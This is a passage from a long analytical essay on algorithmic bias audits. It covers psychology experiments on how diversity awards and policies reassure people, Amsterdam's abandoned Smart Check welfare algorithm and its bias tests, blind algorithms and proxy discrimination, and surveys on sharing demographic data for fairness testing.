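*It's Fair for Us* (Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) found that women reacted much as the White men had, although people who have experienced discrimination might be expected to be harder to reassure. In the first experiment, 113 women read about one of the same two training programmes and saw the same shortlist of seven men and three women. Those who read about the women's programme rated the company's fairness to women at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.85 among the rest, and were less supportive of a lawsuit. A second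 experiment, in which 141 female students read about one woman's lawsuit, had similar results.

In the third experiment, 238 women read an article about a lawsuit against Novartis, with or without a sentence about an award for its treatment of women. This time the effect depended on "benevolent sexism", the belief that women have a superior moral sense and that men should cherish and protect them. Among women who held this belief strongly, the award raised the company's fairness rating by 0.81 points. It made no difference among those who largely rejected the belief.

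Some Latino people also appear to be unmoved by diversity awards. Brady and colleagues describe an experiment by Dover, Major and Kaiser, which involved 135 Latino and White students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination*. Latino participants who believed that society rewards hard work and that differences in status are justified thought a company was fairer to Latinos if it had diversity awards, but those who rejected these beliefs did not. Brady and colleagues found no such pattern among women, so these beliefs don't identify the sceptics in every group.

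*Multicolored blindfolds* (2017) reports three studies of companies whose diversity policies emphasised multiculturalism. Even when objective information pointed to discrimination, both White and minority participants thought these companies were fairer to minorities. They also perceived less racial discrimination and found claims of it less legitimate. Diversity awards from outside the company also made it seem fairer. This is relevant to audits because people might expect an outsider's approval to mean more than a company's own policy.

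#### Diversity awards and biased interviews

Awards can affect how people judge a procedure before it has produced any results. In *Insidious Procedures*, Kirby, Kaiser and Major (2015) analysed answers from 851 American university students about a company that had won an award for either diversity or customer care. The company was considering one of two ways to interview applicants. In a standardised interview, every applicant gets the same questions in the same order. In an unstandardised one, interviewers ask what they like. Research has repeatedly found that unstandardised interviews put minority applicants at a disadvantage.

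The diversity award raised the unstandardised interview's rating for fairness to minorities from 2.63 to 2.92 out of 5, but made no difference to ratings of the standardised interview. The effect was similar for White and minority students, and it also appeared when the company had disclosed that 92% of its employees were White.

White students were more willing to support the unstandardised interviews when the company had the diversity award. Minority students' average support was slightly lower with the award, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may have accepted that the award made the interviews somewhat fairer but still not wanted the company to adopt them. Most of the minority students were Asian American and fewer than 2% of all participants were Black, so the experiment can't show how Black applicants would react.

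The students also may not have been making a mistake. Someone who believes that a company values diversity could reasonably expect its interviewers to use their freedom well. Kirby and colleagues think this explanation unlikely, because even students who read about the diversity award rated unstandardised interviews as less fair to minorities than standardised ones. But this doesn't rule the explanation out, because students could think standardised interviews fairer and still trust the company's interviewers to use their freedom well.

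### How reliable the effect is

The effects on perceived fairness look large in some experiments and modest in others. The table lists these effects by the number of participants analysed.

| Experiment | Diversity structure | People | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues, pay records | Statement and training | 39 | 0.66 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, Novartis | Award | 55 | 0.64 |
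| Kaiser and colleagues, shortlist | Training | 66 | 0.72 |
| Brady and colleagues, shortlist | Training | 113 | 0.68 |
| Brady and colleagues, lawsuit | Training | 141 | 0.62 |
| Brady and colleagues, Novartis | Award | 238 | 0.31 |
| Kaiser and colleagues, promotions | Statement | 243 | 0.21 |
| Kirby and colleagues, unstandardised interviews | Award | 851 in total | 0.26 |

The three largest experiments found the three smallest effects. Small experiments tend to exaggerate effects, because they reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large. An experiment with 33 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Another possible explanation is that training programmes reassure people more than awards or statements do, since every experiment that included training found a large effect. The table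 doesn't show which explanation is right, but expecting a bias audit to have an effect of 0.7 would be unwise.

No independent team seems to have directly replicated the *Presumed Fair* experiments. Kaiser and Major also co-wrote the papers by Brady and Kirby, and the women in Brady's shortlist experiment came from the same recruitment drive as men in the earlier paper. The studies in *Multicolored blindfolds* are therefore valuable as support from other researchers.

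Three larger studies with a related design found effects in the same direction. Hachem and Dover (2024) report them in *The presence of diversity initiatives leads to increased pro-White hiring decisions*, with roughly 870, 880 and 1,900 participants. According to the paper's *Supplementary Outcomes and Analyses*, people in all three were less likely to think a company discriminated against minorities if it had a diversity initiative. The effects were small, at around 0.15 to 0.23 standard deviations.

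Some minority participants in these studies were at least as easy to reassure as White participants. In the second study, the initiative lowered minority participants' average agreement that the company discriminated against minorities from 2.99 to 2.39 on a seven-point scale, but White participants' only from 2.12 to 1.93. In the third, agreement fell significantly among Black and White participants, barely changed among Latino participants and stayed the same among Asian participants. The Black participants' answers don't fit well with the idea that the people most at risk of discrimination see through such measures.

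In the largest study, white participants agreed more strongly that their own race would put them at a disadvantage when the organisation had the initiative (an average of 2.64, compared with 2.09 without it). A published audit for ethnic bias might cause similar suspicion if applicants from the ethnic majority assume that the company will adjust its software against them.

Related studies have had mixed results when repeated. FORRT's *Social identity contingencies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failed attempt to repeat a 2008 finding that signs of fairness increased trust among Black but not White participants when a workplace had few minorities. It is therefore uncertain whether such signs build trust among the people they are meant for. Another entry, *Counterfeit diversity*, records a mostly successful replication of a study in which companies that misrepresented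 their gender diversity seemed less sincere, which suggests that exaggerating may harm companies.

### From diversity policies to bias audits

None of these experiments involved an AI system or a bias audit, so applying their results to audits takes some guesswork. The most obvious difference is that an audit has to measure something. A company can write a diversity statement without knowing how many women it interviews, but an auditor who calculates impact ratios may find a problem that the company then corrects. If audits often lead to corrections, people who think better of an audited company are partly right.

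An audit also produces figures that people can use to judge the company. The promotion charts affected participants' opinions far more than the diversity statement did. A company that published an impact ratio of 0.43 would probably look worse, even if people gave it credit for running the audit.

However, many people will learn only that an audit took place. They resemble the participants who saw no promotion figures, among whom the diversity statement had its clearest effect. For them, "independently audited for bias" may work much like "named a top company for women". It could be even more persuasive, because an audit sounds like a check for the bias a rejected applicant is complaining about. An employer accused of bias could reply that an auditor would have found it, even if the auditor had tested different jobs or combined all the jobs. Audit washing could therefore discourage complaints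 as well as make the company look fairer.

Bias audits could also reassure people less than diversity structures did. Job applicants in the experiments with adverts were sceptical of claims that AI reduces bias, even when a third party had audited the AI. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that a diversity structure might make people wary if they assume the company adopted it after being sued. HireVue's audit could have made people wary in the same way, because it followed a federal complaint.

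Reassurance may also benefit the people a system already favours. *Organizational commitments to equality change how people view women's and men's professional success* reports that people saw men's promotions as fairer in organisations committed to equal opportunities or women's advancement than in those committed to uniform performance standards. They saw women's promotions as less fair in organisations committed to women's advancement. By analogy, an audit might strengthen the belief that successful applicants earned their place, even those who were chosen because the software was biased.

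In the closest evidence from AI, Gaba and colleagues found that many people relied on a one-line warning rather than the figures beside it. But the warning was an unfavourable verdict, and the experiment didn't measure how participants would treat someone who complained.

Researchers could adapt the shortlist experiment to test bias audits directly. Hiring software would pick the same seven men and three women. One group of participants would read nothing about an audit, a second would read that an independent auditor had tested the software for bias, and a third would also see the impact ratio of 0.43. Everyone would then rate the software's fairness and say whether they would support a rejected woman's complaint. If the effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, as the larger studies of diversity structures suggest, each group would need roughly 400 people. If the announcement alone made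 the shortlist look fairer and adding the ratio reversed the effect, lawmakers would have a strong reason to require companies that advertise an audit to include the results in the same notice.

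## Amsterdam's published tests of a welfare algorithm

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, software that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected some of the bias it found, tried the corrected version on real applicants and then abandoned it. Outsiders could follow much of this, so the case is a rare chance to see how people react when a public body tests its own software and gets a bad result.

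Officials hoped the project would earn trust. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw that it was meant to "show the people in Amsterdam we do good and we do fair". Their joint investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

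Amsterdam had a lot of distrust to overcome. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), its main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid benefits has to repay the excess.

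### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. According to Bodaar's figures, investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first review of each welfare application. It scored how likely an application was to need investigation, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. The score depended on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. These did not include sex, nationality or age, so Smart Check was a blind algorithm.

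The city trained the algorithm on about 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. If investigators had been harder on some groups, the algorithm could learn to do the same. The past cases were also unlike ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

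### The data and legal basis for the tests

The people testing Smart Check needed applicants' nationalities, although the software itself didn't. The city compared Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, Western with non-Western nationalities, and men with women. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also mentions age and country of birth. The city didn't check whether the software treated parents differently, but it later gave the journalists figures that let them do so.

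Nationality is not a special category under the GDPR, but it is a poor substitute for ethnicity. A Dutch citizen whose parents came from Suriname counts as Dutch in these tests. So the software could have treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally and still disadvantaged Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities, who were among the victims of the childcare scandal.

Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, finds a legal basis for scoring applicants in Article 53a(6) of the Dutch Participation Act, which gives authorities a general power to investigate. The appeal court for social security cases accepts that this power covers risk profiling. Neither Çapkurt nor Lighthouse Reports names a legal basis for the bias tests. The AI Act's exception did not exist yet, so the case does not show how organisations use it.

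Data protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records, so they sent the city their code, and officials ran it on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust in the city. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

### The first test and the correction

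In May 2022, the city ran the software on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. The software was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

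The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such software. Unlike the algorithm's errors, the caseworkers' errors affected women more than men, and Dutch nationals more than non-Dutch nationals.

These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, which is the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The figures Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show that other measures give different results. The last two columns are calculations, not test results. They assume that a correction makes the city's measure 15% for both groups and leaves the number of rightly flagged people unchanged.

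| | Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, original | Dutch, equalised | Non-Dutch, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 28.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 41.8% | 29.8% |

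The equalised model is fair by the city's measure, but a non-Dutch person whose application is in order still has a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch person. In the bottom row, the gap that disadvantages Dutch people has doubled. A notice saying that "the model wrongly flags equal shares of both groups" would be true, but few readers would infer these other gaps from it.

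Lighthouse Reports found that the actual correction also widened the gap in the bottom row. It calls such trade-offs unavoidable, which is slightly too strong. If one group's applications need investigation more often, no model that wrongly flags some people can make all four rows equal. But a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose that 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality and 60 of 100 with a non-Western one needed investigation. The developers can count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both add up to about 50, and adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Half of each group then appears to need investigation, so details that correlate with nationality do little to help the software predict who needs it.

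This seemed to work. On the same data, the retrained software wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city had not tried to correct the difference between men and women, and it remained. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the software was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In spring 2023 the city put Smart Check in the public register. The entry says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. This was a fair summary of the city's tests at that point.

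### The pilot

The city then tried Smart Check on real applications. The pilot ran from April to August 2023, according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, while Lighthouse Reports says the software was in use from June. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). Staff went through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it on.

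This time the pattern of errors was reversed. The software was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often.

The accounts disagree about how well Smart Check worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluation found that it performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. These findings can't both be right if errors were counted the same way, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more people investigated unnecessarily. One speculative explanation is that the city counted errors after staff had gone through the checklist.

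The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. The journalists say that bias re-emerged, and the city called its analysis inconclusive. If half the applicants were women and half the flagged applications were in order, software that treated women and men alike would still produce a 22% gap between them by chance about 13% of the time. The pilot was too small to show that the software discriminated, let alone rule out discrimination.

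### How a correction can fail in use

Part of the problem was that more than half of the cases used to train the software needed investigation, so it overestimated how many ordinary applicants would. Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low for these applicants, and that the city could easily have fixed this by raising it.

A change in the mix of cases can also undo a correction for bias. The equalised model in the table wrongly flags 15% of each group only because the share with nothing to investigate was 53% among Dutch people in that data and 40% among non-Dutch people. If that share were 90% in both groups, the same model would wrongly flag about 25% of Dutch people and 34% of non-Dutch people. The bias against non-Dutch people would then return, but in the pilot it reversed, so something else must have contributed there.

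Lighthouse Reports offers no firm explanation for the reversal. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those who applied during the pandemic. The staff who decided whether a flag was wrong may also have judged cases differently from the investigators in the first test, which would change the measured bias even if the software behaved the same way. With so few cases, part of the reversal may be due to chance. A company that corrects its hiring software and publishes the new impact ratio faces the same uncertainty, because the ratio describes only the data used to calculate it, and next year's applicants may differ.

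### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the software didn't discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about one more year to improve it. The city council agreed to the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

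Groot Wassink gave the city's reason in a letter of January 2024, which said that it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, objects that nobody can ever do that, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. This is a good objection, particularly since the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, and Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, both found the return to caseworkers hard to accept. Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

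The tests still served the purpose of a bias audit, because without them the city might well have adopted software that it believed to be fairer and more effective than its staff. Publicity seems to have helped too, though by making the bad result harder to ignore rather than by building trust. Groot Wassink told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

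### Objections that a better result could not answer

The strongest opposition to Smart Check came from the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The committee first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. The city's team explained the data, the variables and the bias analysis it had done so far, and answered questions. After two more meetings, the committee advised the city in March 2022 to stop, two months before the test that found bias against men and non-Dutch applicants.

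Some of the committee's objections were about discrimination. For example, it thought that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the city removed age from the model. The committee also objected to the scale of the checks. It wrote that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

A bias test can't address that objection. If 3% of the applications in the pilot were fraudulent, about 47 people committed fraud. Even if Smart Check had caught all of them, about 361 of the 408 people it flagged would not have committed fraud. That number would be the same if the software had treated men and women, and Dutch and non-Dutch people, exactly alike. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt.

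Other critics objected to the purpose of the system. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued mainly that a government shouldn't use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. He also warned that the correction might leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls".

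The city told councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, which gave them less chance to object. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it. She later questioned whether the money would have been better spent on staff who talk to people in person, and said deciding what counts as bias is political.

The city's official advisers were much more positive. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. De Koning may be right, but their fear was reasonable, because the last scandal had recently brought down a government.

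### Two readings of the city's openness

The case can be read as evidence that Amsterdam deserves trust. When the journalists asked for documents and code in early 2023, the city handed them over at once, although other authorities had made them wait for months or years. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city was confident at the time that its system was fair. Under the signalling theory, the early openness is therefore weak evidence, because an organisation that expects good news risks little by sharing it. But the city later ran the journalists' tests on data from the failed pilot, which was much riskier and so is stronger evidence. It also gave up a project its staff had worked on for years.

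Opponents can read the same events as proof that they were right. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, was not surprised by the result and said the risk of discrimination was one of the reasons the council had opposed the pilot. The city had gone ahead against the council's advice, and then found roughly what the council had warned about. Van der Vliet also agreed that the caseworkers' decisions were discriminatory, and said the council had always said so.

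The two readings are compatible, because a resident might trust the city to stop when a test goes badly and still not want it to use such software. None of the critics the journalists interviewed said the tests had made them more willing to accept Smart Check.

The city's openness also varied. Çapkurt notes that the application form told people about the algorithm, but that it is unclear whether the people the algorithm flagged ever learned why. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process. The entry doesn't mention the pilot's findings, so someone who relied on it would see only the favourable result.

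### No measure of residents' trust

Nobody seems to have surveyed Amsterdam's residents about Smart Check before and after the results came out, so the case shows how certain people reacted and how an institution behaved, but not whether public trust changed. The people quoted in the investigation were officials, councillors, experts and activists, most of whom already had firm views.

The most relevant survey is about AI and personal data in general. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, collected 331 responses from Amsterdam residents and held workshops with 30 people, mainly older residents and representatives of youth organisations. Knowing that data collection was lawful did little to reassure people; transparency, consent and trust in whoever held the data mattered more. Respondents considered income data largely off-limits and predictive systems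 for law enforcement unacceptable. Nobody asked them about Smart Check, but they might well have objected to it however fair it was, because it used income data to predict which applications needed investigation.

The city council has since asked for information on trust in the welfare department. Gemeente Amsterdam, the municipal government, records that councillors adopted a motion in December 2023 after investigations into racism and discrimination in the municipality. According to a letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, the motion's requests include regular reports on how much residents trust the department's service and how friendly they find it. These figures would reflect the whole service, including waiting times and the tone of letters, so they could not isolate the effect of a bias test.

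The only evidence about behaviour comes from the pilot, where applicants could refuse to let Smart Check process their data. Çapkurt reports that nobody refused. This is weaker evidence of trust than it might be in a shop or an app, because people who apply for welfare need the money. Some may also not have noticed the option, or may have feared that refusing would look suspicious.

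## Whether avoiding sensitive data earns more trust than testing with it

Testing hiring software for ethnic bias may reassure applicants who fear discrimination, but it may worry those who would rather not tell an employer their ethnicity. A company could instead try to earn trust by never asking applicants about their ethnicity.

This is the opposite symbolic argument mentioned earlier. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius don't find it strong either, and again they give no reasons.

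Not collecting sensitive data is fairly good evidence that a company respects applicants' privacy. Applicants can see that the form has no question about religion, although they can't see whether the company guesses their religion from their names. But leaving out the question is hardly any evidence of fairness, because a biased company can do it as easily as a fair one. The biased company may even prefer to leave it out, since it then has no figures that could embarrass it.

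### An experiment on blind algorithms

The closest experiment concerns blind algorithms, which don't use traits such as sex or ethnicity as inputs. In *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) analysed answers from 557 full-time US workers recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants imagined finding a suitable job whose advert included a notice about AI. Every version of the notice stated that algorithms screened applications and that the company had designed them to be fair with respect to race, gender, age, religion and other protected traits.

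One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the algorithms did not consider these traits and treated applicants equally "by remaining blind". A third read that the algorithms continually screened for disparities, so that Black and white applicants had similar chances of an interview. A fourth read a notice like the third group's, except that it referred only to *qualified* Black and white applicants having similar chances.

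| Notice | Fairness of the procedure | Trust in the company | Interest in applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further detail | 3.35 | 3.25 | 2.86 |
| Blind | 3.57 | 3.30 | 2.97 |
| Similar chances for all | 3.31 | 3.14 | 2.76 |
| Similar chances for the qualified | 3.39 | 3.25 | 2.81 |

The figures are averages on five-point scales. Blindness raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with giving no further detail. The researchers had expected blindness to seem the least fair of the three approaches.

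Trust in the company was only 0.05 points higher with the blind notice, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.24. Trust was also 0.16 points higher with the blind notice than with the promise of similar chances for all, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* quotes Bart as saying that people are likely to view companies with blind algorithms more positively. That statement rests mainly on an indirect effect: a notice that the algorithm was blind made the procedure seem fairer, and participants who thought the procedure fairer also trusted the company more. But the researchers randomly assigned only the notices, so the link between fairness and trust could also arise because some people rate everything higher. Women and participants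 who identified as non-binary or other found the company more attractive when its algorithm was blind, but did not clearly trust it more. Among men, the notice had no clear effect on attraction or trust.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether avoiding sensitive data earns more trust than testing with it. Participants who read that the algorithms screened for disparities were not significantly more likely than the first group to agree that the algorithms would ensure equal outcomes. Perhaps the general promise of fairness in every notice had already given participants that impression. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that this casts doubt on the results for both notices about disparities.

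### How a blind algorithm can discriminate

Blind software can still discriminate through postcodes and other details that correlate with ethnicity, which researchers call proxies. Suppose the invented company's recruiters used to favour group A, and most members of group A live in the north of the city. Software that learns from the recruiters' decisions may then favour northern postcodes, even without data on applicants' ethnicity.

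| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern postcodes | 72 of 320 | 27 of 120 | 22.5% |
| Southern postcodes | 8 of 80 | 18 of 180 | 10% |
| Whole city | 80 of 400 | 45 of 300 | |

Within each part of the city, the software selects both groups at the same rate. The company could truthfully advertise it as blind, even though group B's impact ratio across the whole city is 0.75.

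Removing the postcode would solve the problem in this example, but in practice other details may contain much of the same information. The company wouldn't know it had a problem until it compared the groups. Testers found unequal results in both Amsterdam's Smart Check and the pymetrics models, although neither used ethnicity or nationality as inputs.

So the notice that applicants consider fairest may describe software that treats them less fairly. If a competitor of the invented company collected ethnicity data and corrected such a gap, it would deserve more trust on this point, but it might find its procedure harder to defend to applicants.

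Bart suggests that companies consider adopting blind algorithms and telling applicants about them, and that a company's conduct should match its explanation. This is reasonable advice if the company also tests the results. A company that used blind algorithms instead of testing could attract more applicants while its software continued to discriminate.

### Deciding with a trait and testing with it

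A company can use ethnicity to decide whom to interview, or it can keep ethnicity out of the decision and use it only afterwards to compare results. Most objections to using ethnicity in the decision don't apply to the later comparison, because only the auditor sees each applicant's ethnicity.

None of the notices explained this difference. The blind notice said that the algorithms didn't consider applicants' traits, but not whether the company collected them. A company that kept ethnicity data solely for an annual audit could have published the same notice without lying. The notices about disparities were just as unclear, because they said that the algorithms would "ensure" similar selection rates, which sounds more like adjusting decisions by race than checking them. Participants who disliked this might not have objected to an audit.

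The experiment therefore provides little support for the opposite symbolic argument, which concerns whether an organisation *holds* the data. A better experiment would compare a notice that the company never asks about ethnicity with a notice that it asks, but hides the answers from the software and the recruiters and uses them only to check for bias.

British job applicants already know something like the second arrangement, because many employers include a monitoring form with job applications. *Demographic Data Study*, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a former UK government body, reports on a survey of 4,046 UK adults between December 2022 and January 2023. 72% said they had given information such as their gender or ethnicity when applying for a job, and 77% said doing so would not concern them. The question left out how the employer would use the answers, so many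 people may simply be used to the form.

### Willingness to give data for bias tests

In surveys, most people say they are willing to share personal data for bias tests. In the CDEI study, 65% said they would be comfortable giving demographic information to a third party that helps organisations check the fairness of their services, and 10% said they would be uncomfortable. In another UK government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, 69% were comfortable sharing their ethnicity for fairness tests, while fewer (61%) were comfortable sharing the region they live in.

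The CDEI study also included a conjoint experiment on data-sharing schemes. The table shows, in percentage points, how some purposes and recipients changed the chance that people would choose a scheme. It compares each purpose with a car insurer checking its prices, and each recipient with a large technology company.

| Purpose of the test | Change | Who receives the data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
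| NHS hospital's diagnoses | +13.2 | National statistics agency | +13.1 |
| State pensions | +6.0 | University | +12.4 |
| Employer's review of CVs | +5.8 | Regulator | +10.9 |
| Bank's loans | −0.1 | Consumer organisation | +10.3 |
| Technology company's adverts | −2.1 | Technology start-up | +6.5 |

Who would receive the data affected people's willingness to share it about as much as what it would be used for. Hiring was a moderately popular purpose, and large technology companies were the least popular recipients. The differences between the four most popular recipients are small enough to be due to chance. People were more willing to share their ethnicity than their disability status (by 5.1 points) or sexuality (by 9.7 points), so tests for bias against disabled or gay applicants may be harder to run than tests for ethnic bias.

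He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, put similar questions to job seekers in European countries where the GDPR applies, and analysed answers from 795 people. Participants rated how acceptable they found each part of a scheme for monitoring hiring software. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The scores are average ratings, not percentages of people.

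Participants rated research centres 77 as the place to store the data, non-profit organisations 73 and specialised commercial companies 57. They rated auditing agencies and regulators 74 as the body running the monitoring, compared with 64 for companies that develop hiring software. They also rated using the data to develop and evaluate software (79) higher than using it only for evaluation (72). They may see a test as more worthwhile if somebody uses the results to improve the system.

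#### People at risk of discrimination

Neither survey found that people from minorities were more reluctant to share sensitive data, even though the harms of a leak or misuse would fall mainly on them. In the CDEI study, preferences did not vary with ethnicity, sex or social grade. People whose health problem or disability limited them a lot were more willing than others to share their disability status.

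He and colleagues recruited 300 extra non-white participants to make it easier to compare white and non-white participants. Wherever the two groups differed significantly, the non-white participants were more accepting.

| Part of the scheme | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial company stores the data | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Companies developing hiring software run the monitoring | 61.5 | 66.6 |
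| Protection is limited to anonymisation and encryption | 73.6 | 80.2 |
| Monitors use the data to develop and evaluate software | 76.9 | 81.0 |

This pattern may arise because people who expect discrimination have more to gain from a test that finds it. Participants who had experienced discrimination in job applications also gave less weight to privacy protection when choosing between schemes.

These results weaken the opposite symbolic argument, because refusing to collect the data would protect minorities from something that many of them seem willing to accept. However, people who join survey panels have already agreed to answer personal questions for money. He and colleagues also gave their participants a lesson that real applicants don't get, on how hiring software can become biased and how data could help, and made them pass a short quiz. In *Public attitudes to data and AI*, only 47%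 of people with very low digital familiarity were comfortable sharing their ethnicity, 22 points below the general figure. Online surveys are likely to miss many people like them.

### Relying on volunteers

Voluntary collection respects people who would rather not answer, but the data may be too sparse to use. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. The figure for pymetrics applicants was about 40%. In CDEI's polling, 65% said they would be comfortable sharing. The gap between 6% and 65% partly reflects differences in the questions and countries, and many members may never have noticed LinkedIn's survey, but it is also clearly much easier to tell a pollster you would share your data than to fill in a form.

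If 6% of the invented company's 300 applicants from group B answered, an auditor would have data on 18 people, and the software would probably have selected two or three of them. One more selection could change the audit result from a fail to a pass.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. According to Osoba and colleagues, the corrected figures showed which group was worse off but did not reliably show the size of the gap, which developers need to know to fix it.

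Payment could persuade more people to share their data. On He and colleagues' scale, giving data without payment scored 40, below neutral, while a $1 gift card scored 59 and a $5 card scored 80. Payment influenced participants' choices between schemes more than any other feature, although they ranked it least important when asked directly. Paying each of the invented company's 700 applicants $5 would cost only $3,500. But money might persuade the poorest applicants to give up data they would rather keep private, and He and colleagues warn that this could undermine free consent.

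### Leaving the data with someone else

If an outside body collected the data, a company could truthfully say that it never sees applicants' ethnicity and that someone checks its software for ethnic bias, which would satisfy both symbolic arguments. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that Statistics Netherlands or researchers approved by a regulator could hold the data, but say the cost and practicality need more study. RTAU's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022), a UK government blog post, describes a version in which people give their details once to a third party instead of to every service they use.

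This arrangement suits public opinion, since both surveys found that people prefer research and public-interest bodies to commercial ones. A test run this way can be as accurate as one the company runs itself. But the arrangement concentrates risk, because a custodian that served 50 employers would hold data on everyone who had applied to any of them, and a single break-in could expose it all. The EU's exception could also make the arrangement difficult, because it bans passing the data to other parties.

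Secure multi-party computation, the cryptographic method mentioned earlier, can reduce the risk by splitting each answer in two. In the version that He and colleagues describe, the third party adds a secret random number to the numerical code for a person's group to make one share, and subtracts the same random number from the code to make the other. If the code for group B is 1 and the random number is 37, the shares are 38 and −36. The company stores one share and the third party stores the other. Neither share reveals the group by itself, but their average is 1, the code for group B. The two organisations can use the shares to calculate selection rates.

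In this version, the third party knows the answer when it makes the shares, so people have to trust it to delete the original and the random number. The company may also be able to identify someone from the results, for example if a report shows that the software selected the only applicant from a small group. Setting a minimum group size prevents this, but then nobody tests for bias against the smallest groups.

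Participants liked split storage, and adding it to anonymisation and encryption raised the score from 76 to 86. They saw both options one after the other with a visual explanation, so a line about it in a real privacy notice would probably have a smaller effect.

### Estimating groups instead of asking

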